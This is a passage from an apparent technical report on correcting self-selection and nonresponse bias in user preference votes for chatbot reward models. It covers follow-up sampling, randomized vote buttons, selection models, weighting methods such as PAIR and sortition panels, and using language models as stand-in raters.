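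The original method assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* and compute worst-case bounds for people who answer neither the first request nor the follow-up. In the example, A's share is 27% if all 400 of these people prefer B, and 67% if they all prefer A. The 600 replies narrow the worst-case range from 99 points to 40, but the range still includes a majority for A. To rule out that majority without assuming anything about the remaining silent users, the company would need replies from about 91% of its sample.

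At least one mail survey has come close to that figure. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers randomly selected 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. A chatbot company can shorten its request to a single question, but its users may be harder to persuade.

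Even with 600 replies, the result is harder to overturn than the original vote. For a majority to prefer A, about 66% of the people who prefer B and 54% of the people who prefer A would have to reply, a gap of 12 percentage points. In the original vote, a gap of a third of a percentage point was enough to turn an even split into a 58% win.

The follow-up also has to measure the same thing as the vote. Coppock and colleagues call this outcome stability. It fails if people answer differently in person than by mail, if payment influences their answers, or if their views change between the vote and the follow-up. A programmer who preferred A's code on Monday may discover by Friday that it doesn't run. The company might value the later opinion more, but the difference between 58% and 45% would then partly reflect experience with the answers instead of selection.

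To check for this, the company could send the same follow-up to a random sample of people who did vote. If only 50% of them now chose A, 8 points of the gap would have nothing to do with who voted.

Asking paid raters to judge the comparisons that users left unrated, as Meta's researchers did for BlenderBot 3, avoids contacting users again. But if the raters' judgments differ from the users', the difference could come from who is judging rather than from selection.

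### Randomly changing how easy it is to vote

The company can change the voting buttons instead of contacting silent users. Suppose it randomly shows some comparisons with the usual small buttons and others with large ones. The two groups have the same preferences on average, so if the decision to vote were unrelated to preference, A would get about the same share of votes in both. But A gets 58% with small buttons, where 1% of users vote, and 53% with large buttons, where 5% vote.

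Either the votes in at least one group are biased, or the large buttons changed how people vote. For example, some users may have clicked at random to clear the screen. If everyone who would use the small buttons would also use the large ones, the large buttons bring in 40,000 extra votes per million comparisons, about 52% of them for A. That 52% could also arise with no selection at all, if 78% of the extra voters clicked at random and the rest preferred A 58% of the time. The company could look for random clicking by checking how long people had the answers on screen before they clicked.

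A shift in A's share could also come from selection on characteristics the company records. For example, large buttons may bring in more phone users, which the company could correct by weighting. Hidden selection becomes the more likely explanation if the shift remains among users with the same recorded characteristics.

For *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Norway in spring 2020, soon after the country's first lockdown. They invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work and randomly varied the chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The participation rate was 45.7% without a prize and about 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance of winning.

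Among participants who had no chance of a prize, 3.4% had lost their job or been furloughed. The share was 3.4 points higher among those with the best chances. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status widened the gap to 7.2 points, so these characteristics did not explain it. The prize probably didn't change what people reported, because 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records, with little difference between groups.

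The records also showed that the prizes had made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, 57% of adults had a job, compared with 63% of participants who were offered no prize and 68% of those offered the best chances of winning one.

An unchanged share would not have ruled out hidden selection. If the large buttons made everyone five times as likely to vote, k would stay the same, and so would A's share. In the 50% world, A would get 58% with either set of buttons, and the experiment would not reveal the 8-point bias.

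The experiment may also be too small to detect hidden selection. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had found little evidence of such selection, and concluded that the study could have detected differences large enough to matter in only one of its variables.

Biases in different groups can also cancel out. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, used a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an American online panel. Half were assigned to get political questions in the usual way. The other half could choose whether to discuss politics, sports, films or health, which cut the response rate to the political questions from 61% to 22%. For approval of Donald Trump, Bailey found no sign of hidden selection in the sample as a whole. But after a correction based on the experiment, the share of white Republicans who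 strongly approved fell from 49% to 34%, and the share of white Democrats who strongly disapproved fell from 87% to 65%. Eager respondents in both parties seem to have held stronger views than reluctant ones.

### From a test to an estimate

The button experiment can show that the votes are biased, but the company also wants to know A's true share. For that, it has to extrapolate from the 5% of users who vote with large buttons to the 95% who don't.

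The economist James Heckman developed a widely used method for this in the 1970s. His selection model gives each person an unseen strength of preference for A, like the index in the previous section, and a willingness to vote. A person votes if their willingness is above a threshold. The model assumes that the two quantities jointly follow a bell-curve distribution and may be correlated. If the correlation is zero, there is no hidden selection. If it is positive, people who are more willing to vote tend to prefer A. Large buttons lower the threshold for voting but don't change preferences.

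The company knows two response rates and two shares for A. The model has four unknowns: the two thresholds, the average strength of preference and the correlation. Fitting it to the results above gives a correlation of about 0.21 and a true share for A of 36%. The model fits all four results exactly, but other models with four unknowns can too, so the fit is no evidence that the bell curves are right.

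Bailey uses a different formula, in which the experiment changes the log-odds of responding by the same amount regardless of a person's opinion. In the button experiment, the large buttons would then multiply the odds of voting by the same factor for people who prefer A and people who prefer B. The table shows what this and three other assumptions imply for the same votes.

| Assumption | A's true share |
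|---|---|
| Remaining silent users resemble the voters added by the large buttons | 52% |
| Heckman's bell curves | 36% |
| Equal effect on everyone's log-odds of voting | 11% |
| Support for A falls in a straight line as reluctance to vote rises | Below zero, which is impossible |

The third figure is so extreme because, under that formula, raising the response rate hardly changes A's share when few people vote. If users were evenly split, the formula would predict a drop from 58% to only 57.7% as the response rate rose from 1% to 5%. It can produce a drop to 53% only if the original votes were overwhelmingly biased towards A.

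An even split could still produce the drop if the large buttons raised the voting rate by a larger factor among people who prefer B (from 0.84% to 4.7%) than among people who prefer A (from 1.16% to 5.3%). This could easily happen if people who prefer the short answer B tend to leave early and the large buttons prompt them to vote before they go. The experiment would then have correctly detected the bias, but the formula's estimate would be 39 points too low.

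Bailey's own experiment had much higher response rates, so it required less extrapolation. There, 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote in the next November elections. Ordinary weighting lowered the figure to 75%, and the correction lowered it to about 57%, which is closer to typical midterm turnout. This is encouraging, but the survey measured how certain people said they were to vote, not whether they voted.

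*Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post on the debate about Bailey's proposals, summarizes a comment by the statistician Sharon Lohr. She described three accounts of who responds that fit the same data perfectly, and Bailey's method suits only some of them. The political scientist Shiro Kuriwaki supports more research on such experiments but warns that "no leverage comes for free". Bailey replied that ordinary weighting also depends on the strong assumption that answers are missing at random.

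The Norwegian survey is a tougher test because the true answers are on record. Dutz and colleagues used the random prizes to fit Heckman's model, which estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%. The true figure was 57%, and the uncorrected survey estimate was much closer.

### Early and late votes

A company that sends reminders can also compare people who vote immediately with people who vote later. Suppose A gets 58% of the immediate votes, 54% of those cast after one reminder and 50% of those cast after a second. If the trend continues among people who never vote, most of them prefer B.

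In *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) turn this idea into an estimate. They make the same bell-curve assumption as Heckman's model but replace the random variation in buttons or prizes with successive reminders sent to everyone who hasn't answered. They applied the method to surveys of undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had a 16% response rate. Among respondents, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to intend to become entrepreneurs. The corrected gap was 15 points, because men with such plans seemed more likely to respond than other men, and women with such plans less likely than other women.

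With three or more requests, analysts can partly test the method. They fit the model to the answers that followed the first two requests, then check how well it predicts the later answers. The model passed this test on the Wisconsin data, but the test covers only people who eventually answered, and most of the students never did.

Late responders can be a poor guide to people who never respond. In Norway, people who answered after a reminder were less likely to have a job than those who answered earlier, whereas the prizes attracted people who were more likely to have one. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. Reminders reach people who missed the invitation but reveal little about those who declined.

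Chatbot users may differ in the same way. A reminder could bring in votes from people who had overlooked the buttons and are evenly split between A and B. If most silent users had seen the buttons but left because B had already answered their question, these late votes would overstate silent users' support for A.

Dutz and colleagues modeled both kinds of nonparticipant. They used the prizes to learn about people who decline the invitation and the reminders to learn about people who miss it. The model's estimates were closer to the official records than those of the older methods. A chatbot company could copy the design by randomizing the buttons and sending reminders.

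Another problem is that reminders aren't random, and people's opinions can change between the first request and the last. Harris and colleagues recommend asking about things that don't change, such as whether someone was ill on a particular date. They also warn that rapid reminders could annoy people into answering carelessly. For chatbot votes, the company could record whether the user had tried out an answer before voting.

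### Assigning comparisons at random

The designs so far vary who responds, but another approach removes people's choice of what to judge. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 study that did this with users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Listeners could normally choose which songs to rate, from one to five stars. In the study, each participant instead got ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each.

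The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the assigned songs than for the songs participants had chosen to rate. Most participants (64.85%) said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

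*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares two related Yahoo datasets, one with ratings of songs that users chose and one with ratings of random songs. When users chose the songs, one star was the most common rating, followed by five stars. When the songs were random, ratings became less common with each additional star.

Changing tastes are unlikely to explain the gap in the original study, because about 1,700 ratings appeared in both sets and agreed well. But LaunchCast played more of what its users liked, so they had heard few of the songs they would have rated badly. Random assignment removed the effects of both the playlist and the decision to rate, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

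Marlin and colleagues then used the random ratings to estimate how likely a rating of each star value was to enter the ordinary data. For each value, they divided the share of all possible ratings that were on record with that value by that value's share of the random ratings. A five-star rating had a 22.5% chance of being on record and a one-star rating had a 1.4% chance, a ratio of 16. These estimates required random ratings from only 400 people.

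The same calculation works for votes. In the running example, 0.58% of all comparisons have a vote for A. If a random assignment showed that 50% of people prefer A, the response rate among those who prefer A would be 0.58%/50% = 1.16%.

Correcting for these rates made predictions much more accurate. The researchers trained models on self-chosen ratings and tested them on random ones. A standard model was off by 1.21 stars on average, while a model that used the estimated rates was off by 0.71. When the second model had to learn the rates itself, with the estimates only as a guide, it was still more accurate than the standard model, but its error was well above 0.71. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the self-chosen ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs.

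A chatbot developer could test reward models in the same way, on randomly assigned comparisons instead of held-out votes. In the earlier warmth example, this test would favour the model that most users agree with, provided users judged every comparison they were assigned.

Deciding whose prompts to assign is harder. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, since paid raters may not know the subject. Someone who gets a stranger's prompt may not know whether the stranger wanted a quick fix or an explanation. The developer could instead ask people to judge a random selection from their own recent chats. They would still know what they wanted, but they might have forgotten the details or already tried one of the answers.

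Random assignment doesn't make the participants representative. The LaunchCast listeners had clicked a link to join the study. If people who prefer A are more likely to join a chatbot panel, A's share will be too high even if every member judges exactly the comparisons they are assigned. The developer could reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of users to the panel and following up with those who decline.

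### Recruiting through several channels

A developer can also have people recruited in different ways judge the same comparisons. Suppose volunteers in the app prefer A 58% of the time, a paid panel 52%, and a sample of randomly chosen addresses 47%. If all three groups got the same instructions and were weighted to the same population, the three figures can't all be right. HUMAINE, which recruited everyone through Prolific, could recruit through a second channel to check for self-selection that its quotas don't remove.

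Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, made such a comparison with a survey of 19,820 Americans around the 2022 midterm elections. Some respondents came from probability samples, in which chance determines who is invited. These samples used random addresses, random phone numbers and a randomly recruited panel. Other respondents had volunteered for online panels or came from companies that combine several such panels. The researchers weighted each group using the same method.

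The most accurate channel depended on the question. Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives. The probability samples of adults gave 51.2% and the volunteers 48.8%. Two random samples of registered voters, contacted by mail and text message, were the least accurate on this question. The volunteers were somewhat more accurate on the number of children born since 2012. The probability samples were more accurate on whether a household paid for internet access, which most of the volunteer samples underestimated.

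Random invitations don't guarantee a random sample of respondents, because people decide whether to reply. In this survey, response rates in the probability samples ranged from 0.8% to 6%. Agreement between channels doesn't rule out selection bias either. If people who dislike being asked for their opinion tend to prefer short answers, every channel could miss them and overstate support for long ones.

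Enns and colleagues could tell which channel produced the most accurate estimates because they had election results and birth records. A chatbot developer has no such record of people's preferences. It could ask recruits who use its chatbot how often they use it and compare their answers with its logs, but a channel that produces accurate estimates of usage may still produce inaccurate estimates of whether people prefer A.

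### Cost, burden and consent

Following up with 1,000 silent users interrupts few people and requires only one question each. If the company paid $5 per reply, 600 replies would cost $3,000. A higher payment might produce more replies but could also attract people who click without reading.

The button experiment needs no payments, but it affects many more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 53%, the company would need about 1,600 votes in each group. At response rates of 1% and 5%, that means about 160,000 comparisons with small buttons and 32,000 with large ones. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about six times as many. Making the buttons impossible to ignore would reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it would also encourage people to click at random.

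A probability sample of the public costs more per answer. Enns and colleagues report a 4.3% response rate for letters to random addresses, so 600 answers would take about 14,000 letters. But a probability sample is the only one of these designs that can reach people who have never used the chatbot, which matters if the target population includes them.

The designs also require different permissions. To follow up, the company must keep a record of the chat and contact the user about it. Some users will have refused to allow this, and it may be impossible for people who weren't logged in. Assigning one user's prompts to another exposes private text to a stranger, so the company needs the first user's permission and has to remove personal details. If users refuse permission for a tenth of all comparisons, the worst-case bounds will be 10 percentage points wide even if everyone else replies.

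## Weighting and modelling the decision to respond

A developer that can't collect new votes can still adjust the ones it has. It can give more weight to people who rarely vote, estimate how likely each person was to vote, or predict the missing votes. Each method needs some information about the people who didn't vote and corrects only for differences captured by that information.

### Giving under-represented raters more weight

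The simplest adjustment is post-stratification, which HUMAINE used with census data. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the raters. If women make up half of the population but a third of the raters, each woman's votes get a weight of 1.5 and each man's a weight of 0.75. To train a reward model, a developer multiplies each vote's contribution to the training error by the rater's weight.

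In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a version that copies judgments instead. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each judgment that many times. In the example, multiplying by 4/3 gives weights of 2 and 1, so the training data contain every woman's judgment twice.

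They tested PAIR on judgments of tweets, not on preferences between answers. For each of 3,000 tweets, they took 12 real yes-or-no judgments of whether it was offensive and 12 of whether it was hate speech. They then imagined a population with two equally common types of people. Lenient people were less likely to call a tweet offensive than the real judges had been, and strict people were more likely to, by the same margin of between 5 and 30 percentage points. From these probabilities they generated four training sets:

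| Training set | Lenient judgments per tweet | Strict judgments per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, full size | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The team trained RoBERTa, an older language model often used to classify text, five times on each set. To measure calibration, they compared the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of real judges who called it offensive. Calibration was worse with the two skewed sets, and it got worse as the gap between lenient and strict people widened. The adjusted set did about as well as the representative one.

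F1, a common accuracy score based only on the model's yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed between the four sets. To see how this can happen, suppose half the population is lenient and half is strict, and 50% of the lenient people and 90% of the strict people find a tweet offensive, which is 70% overall. With nine lenient judgments and three strict ones, the expected share of "offensive" judgments is 60%. A model that learns either number will label the tweet offensive, so F1 won't change. A reward model would be more sensitive to the error, because it learns how far apart two scores are. A 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, and a 60% preference to 0.41.

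PAIR did not fix the models for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the judgments. Eckman and colleagues suspect that there were too few positive judgments for the adjustment to have much effect, and note that calibration measures are less reliable for rare labels. When they kept only the tweets on which the real judges were most evenly split, they saw signs of improvement for hate speech too. They generated each training set only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

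Copying a judgment also doesn't add a new opinion. If a tweet's three strict judges happen to be stricter than most strict judges, using their judgments twice doubles the effect of that accident. The model is trained on twelve judgments, but by a standard formula for unequal weights, the nine distinct ones carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones.

### When nobody recorded the trait that matters

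In the simulation, judges differed systematically only in their type, and the researchers knew every judge's type. Real datasets rarely meet these conditions. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, available preference data typically contains a prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. Even if a developer asks raters about themselves, it has to guess which questions to ask, and it needs reliable population figures for the same characteristics. Some raters also give false answers.

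Weighting on a characteristic that is only loosely related to the important one may remove very little of the bias. Suppose, as before, that half the population is lenient and half is strict, and that lenient people are twice as likely to become raters. Strict people then make up 33.3% of raters instead of 50%. The developer knows only whether each rater is under or over 40. The two age groups are the same size, and 40% of the younger group and 60% of the older group are strict.

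Strict people make up 25% of the younger raters and 43% of the older ones. If the developer weights the two age groups equally, the strict share of the weighted data is the average of these, 33.9%. The weighted raters then match the population's ages exactly, but the adjustment has removed only 0.6 points of a 16.7-point shortfall. Age is related both to who takes part and to how people judge, but weighting by age corrects little because most of the selection happens within each age group.

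### A panel drawn by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply demographic weighting to real preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lot, and organizers of citizens' assemblies use it to pick members who resemble the public. The data are 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics alongside their scores for several models' answers.

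The team set quotas to match American adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size qualified, so a program chose a lottery over them that made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

The team used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each one by their chance of being drawn. Both methods count all of a rater's comparisons, however many there are, as one person's contribution. They compared these methods with training on the full dataset without weights, and on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM marks as representative of the United States. All the models were versions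 of Meta's Llama, trained with Direct Preference Optimization.

To evaluate them, the team used a constitution for AI systems with 75 clauses, which about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. For the largest Llama model, the results were:

| Comparison | Share of rankings won by the first |
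|---|---|
| Hard panel against full dataset | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against American subset | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against full dataset | 52.0% |

Two smaller models produced the same order. Sana and colleagues take the results as evidence that representative raters move a model towards the public's values. This may be right, but other explanations also fit the results.

The soft panel's result is the main reason to doubt that representativeness explains the hard panel's success. The paper proves that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard-panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the explanation, we would expect the soft panel to do nearly as well as the hard panel, but it won only 52% of its comparisons. Even that small lead could come from either the weighting or the equal influence the soft panel gave each rater before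 weighting, since the full dataset gave prolific raters more influence.

The hard panel's data was also repeated more often, because every model trained for the same number of steps. This meant about 20 passes through the panel's small dataset, compared with two through the full one. The team checked whether this mattered by training on the hard panel's data for fewer steps. The order stayed the same, but the shorter run still made about 12 passes. The comparison did not include a model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have helped to separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

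The main experiments also used a single draw from the lottery. The 95% interval for the hard panel's win over the full dataset, 60.2% to 63.4%, comes from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different panel of 145 people. The panel drawn may have suited the constitution better than most.

Finally, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, with 27 in Britain and 62 elsewhere. The panel still met every quota because country was not one of the seven attributes. If 60% of Americans and 45% of people elsewhere preferred an answer, support in this panel would be 51%, even though the panel matched American adults in age, religion and education. Sana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe it as a compromise to keep the pool large enough. The mix of countries also makes it harder to attribute the hard panel's win over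 the American subset to closeness to American opinion.

### Estimating each person's chance of voting

Post-stratification needs at least one respondent in every group, which becomes difficult when an analyst uses many characteristics at once. The alternative is to fit a model that predicts each person's response propensity from all the characteristics. The analyst then weights each vote by 1 divided by the voter's estimated propensity, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. The arithmetic is the same as for prompts with recorded selection probabilities, but here the analyst has to estimate the probabilities.

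The documentation of *nonprobsvy*, software for analysing self-selected surveys, lists the main assumptions. Answers must be missing at random, which corresponds to setting φ to 0 in the survey index. Everyone in the target population must also have some chance of taking part, so that population cannot include people who never use the chatbot.

A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, which predicts what each person would have chosen:

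estimate = average prediction for everyone + weighted average of (actual vote − prediction) among voters.

The weights are again 1 divided by the estimated propensity. The second term uses the voters to correct mistakes in the predictions. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right, provided the assumptions above hold.

The code example from the start of the report shows that the combined estimate is right if either model is right. Code makes up 20% of the comparisons, with a response rate of 3% and 70% support for A. The rest have a response rate of 0.5% and 40% support, so A's true share is 46%. Suppose the analyst's prediction model wrongly gives 58% for every comparison, but the propensities are right. The predictions are 12 points too low for code and 18 points too high for the rest. Weighting by the correct propensities gives a correction of 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 18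 = −12 points, which brings 58% down to 46%. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities wrong, the average prediction error is zero in both groups, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate is again 46%.

| Example | Predictions | Propensities | Estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 58% for everyone | Correct for each kind of prompt | 46% | 46% |
| Code | Correct for each kind of prompt | 1% for everyone | 46% | 46% |
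| Code | 58% for everyone | 1% for everyone | 58% | 46% |
| 50% world | 58% for everyone | 1% for everyone | 58% | 50% |

In the last row, where the selection is hidden, both models fit the company's records perfectly. Users vote on 1% of every kind of comparison, and 58% of the votes for every kind favour A, but the estimate is still 8 points too high. Double robustness protects against a poor description of the recorded characteristics, but not against a characteristic that was never recorded. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) makes the general point that no estimate of the nonrespondents' average from the observed data alone is strongly robust.

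The method would work if the company knew the true response rate for each side. In the 50% world, dividing the 5,800 votes for A by their 1.16% response rate gives 500,000, and so does dividing the 4,200 votes for B by their 0.84% rate. But the company needs evidence from outside the votes to get those rates, such as the random ratings that Marlin and colleagues collected from radio listeners.

### Separating liking from clicking

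Votes at least show which answer someone rejected. Actions such as copying an answer are harder to interpret, but developers have a reason to use them, since paid annotation is costly, as Wang, Pan and colleagues point out in *CausalRM*. ImplicitRM, the method for learning from copies introduced earlier, models the decision to act together with the preference. It treats the observed feedback as a product:

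copied = liked × willing to act,

where each term is 1 or 0. This puts every answer in one of four groups. An answer that the user copied was liked by someone willing to act. An answer that the user didn't copy may have been liked by someone unwilling to act, disliked by someone willing, or disliked by someone unwilling.

Two small networks, both reading the same encoding of the prompt and answer, estimate y, the probability that a user likes the answer, and t, the probability that the user is willing to act. If the two are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is

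y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 80% and t is 10%, the formula gives 78%, so the training program counts each uncopied answer as 78% of a liked example and 22% of a disliked one. It does the same for willingness to act, updates both networks to fit these fractions, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues ran three simulations, including the HelpSteer one described earlier. The table compares ImplicitRM with the ordinary corrections on all three datasets, using R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method explained. The naive method makes no correction and treats a missing response as dislike.

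| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, ahead of these and a dozen other methods. Both parts of the method contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its R² fell to 0.68 when it no longer allowed for users liking an answer they hadn't copied, and to 0.65 when it no longer learned how willingness to act varied. The ordinary corrections sometimes did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues attribute the corrections' weakness to false negatives, which arise from treating uncopied answers as disliked.

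### Why the split is not unique

The data show only the copy rate, y × t. In the earlier example, 80% liking with 10% willingness and 40% liking with 20% willingness fit the 8% copy rate equally well. ImplicitRM's update can't distinguish them because both are stable solutions. Starting from 80% and 10%, the update counts 78% of the uncopied answers as liked. Adding the copied answers gives 0.08 + 0.92 × 78% = 80%, the starting value. Starting from 40% and 20%, it counts 35% of the uncopied answers as liked and returns to 40%.

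The problem is well known in research on positive-unlabelled learning, where some cases are confirmed positives and many are unknown. In hospital records, for example, a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody tested for the disease. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls the problem ill-defined for this reason.

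*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the probability that an example is truly positive and the probability that a positive example is labelled both follow logistic curves in the recorded features. The data then determine the two curves, but not which curve belongs to which probability. For example, if one curve rises with an answer's length and the other falls, users may like long answers but rarely copy them, or they may dislike long answers but copy most of the ones they like. The paper resolves this ambiguity by also assuming that the features have a stronger overall influence on the true label than on the chance of labelling. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) also relies on logistic curves and lists their specific form as a limitation.

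ImplicitRM has the same symmetry. Its two networks have the same structure and input, and swapping their roles swaps their training formulas. Nothing in the published objective therefore makes one network learn preference and the other learn willingness to act. Which network learns which must depend on the starting values or other details of training.

Bekker and Davis suggest a more concrete assumption, that some cases in each group are certain to be positive. The share of those cases with a label then gives the group's labelling rate. For example, a chatbot company might believe that everyone likes a correct answer to a simple factual question. If users copy 10% of those answers, the company can infer that they copy 10% of the factual answers they like. A copy rate of 8% for another factual answer would then mean that 80% of users like it. But if only 80% of users like the reference answers,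 users copy 12.5% of the answers they like, and the same 8% copy rate means that 64% like the other answer. The company must also assume that users are equally likely to copy any factual answer they like.

ImplicitRM succeeded in a simulation that was easier than the problem it was designed for. Wang and colleagues designed it for users who copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. But to create the missing feedback, they made willingness to act depend only on the true rating, then randomly hid or revealed positive ratings to reach a chosen total. A liked factual answer was therefore as likely to keep its positive rating as a liked conversational one. Answers that more people like still receive more visible feedback under this scheme, so even the naive method can learn the right order, though it would misjudge how much people like each answer. Meta's users clicked Love on farewells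 more readily than on facts, and that habit could reverse the order.

Feedback was also far more plentiful than in practice. When the researchers varied the share of liked answers with visible feedback, they went no lower than 10%, whereas real chatbots often receive reactions to less than 1% of all answers. The "preferences" in PKU-SafeRLHF were ratings of how severe an answer's potential harm was, not users' own tastes. The results show that ImplicitRM can recover hidden ratings under these conditions, but not that it can infer what real users thought when they copied nothing.

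### Asking a language model to stand in for absent raters

If a group is missing from the data, a developer could ask a language model to vote as a member of that group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, by Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), tests this on 23 openly available models. Each model rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale, first without a demographic profile and then with one. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the ratings that people in each group had given to the same text. The human data contained 43,402 judgments from 971 people.

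When the models were given no profile, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Developers who use such a model as a neutral extra rater could therefore add weight to groups that their data already over-represent.

Profiles helped 10 of the 11 models without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but profiles moved the models slightly closer to the ratings of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest drops in similarity were on offensiveness. When Occhipinti and colleagues told a model to answer as a Black woman, its similarity to Black women's ratings fell by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did not respond better to profiles than smaller ones.

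The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black people rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian people rated politeness lower than average, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

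These tests concern ratings of single texts, so newer models or comparisons between chatbot answers might give better results. But even a model that reproduced the real ratings perfectly would only show what people who agreed to rate texts think. The developer would still have to assume, for example, that older people who never take part think the same as older raters.

A model trained on the company's own votes is an even worse substitute. If 50% of people actually prefer A, the model would still learn that 58% do and fill in the 990,000 missing votes at that rate. The company would then have a million votes with the same 8-point bias and an apparent margin of error of a tenth of a point.

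If the company also has a random follow-up sample, it can use simulated votes more safely as the predictions in a doubly robust estimate. Suppose the model predicts 58% support for A both among silent users and among the people in the follow-up, but only 45% of the people in the follow-up choose A. Subtracting the 13-point difference brings the estimate for silent users to 45%. This cancels the model's bias because the company controls who is in the sample, except for those who don't reply. If the model predicts individual preferences well, the estimate will also be more precise than one based on the follow-up replies alone.

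### When adjustment helps and when it hurts

Weighting removes the part of the error that comes from the mix of recorded groups and leaves the part that arises within each group. With hidden selection, this reduces the total error if the two parts have the same sign, but can increase it if they have opposite signs.

In the code example, the company sees 58% support for A, and weighting by the kind of prompt lowers this to 46%. This assumes that the votes within each kind of prompt are representative. Suppose instead that people who prefer A are 1.2 times as likely to vote as people who prefer B, for both code and other prompts. A's true share is then 42%. Weighting still reduces the error from 16 points to 4, although it doesn't correct for the hidden selection.

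Now suppose that within each kind of prompt, people who prefer A are only 0.6 times as likely to vote as people who prefer B, perhaps because those who prefer B vote to complain about the other answer. The same votes then imply a true share of 58%, which matches the raw figure. The raw figure is right because two errors cancel. Too many votes on code raise it by 12 points, and the lower voting rate among people who prefer A lowers it by 12. Weighting removes only the first error, so the weighted estimate is 12 points too low.

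| Selection | Raw share for A | Weighted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More votes on code, k = 1.2 within each kind of prompt | 58% | 46% | 42% |
| Equal response rates for every kind of prompt, k = 1.38 (50% world) | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| More votes on code, k = 0.6 within each kind of prompt | 58% | 46% | 58% |

In the middle case, the company can see that weighting changes nothing, but the same would happen if there were no bias at all. It can't distinguish the first case from the third, because the recorded votes and the response rates for each kind of prompt are the same in both. A large change after weighting is therefore not evidence that the new figure is better. More elaborate methods based on the same records have the same limit, whether they use estimated propensities, two models or a language model's guesses. Following up with a random sample of the users who didn't vote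 could show which of these two cases holds, because about 42% of them would choose A in the first case and about 58% in the third.
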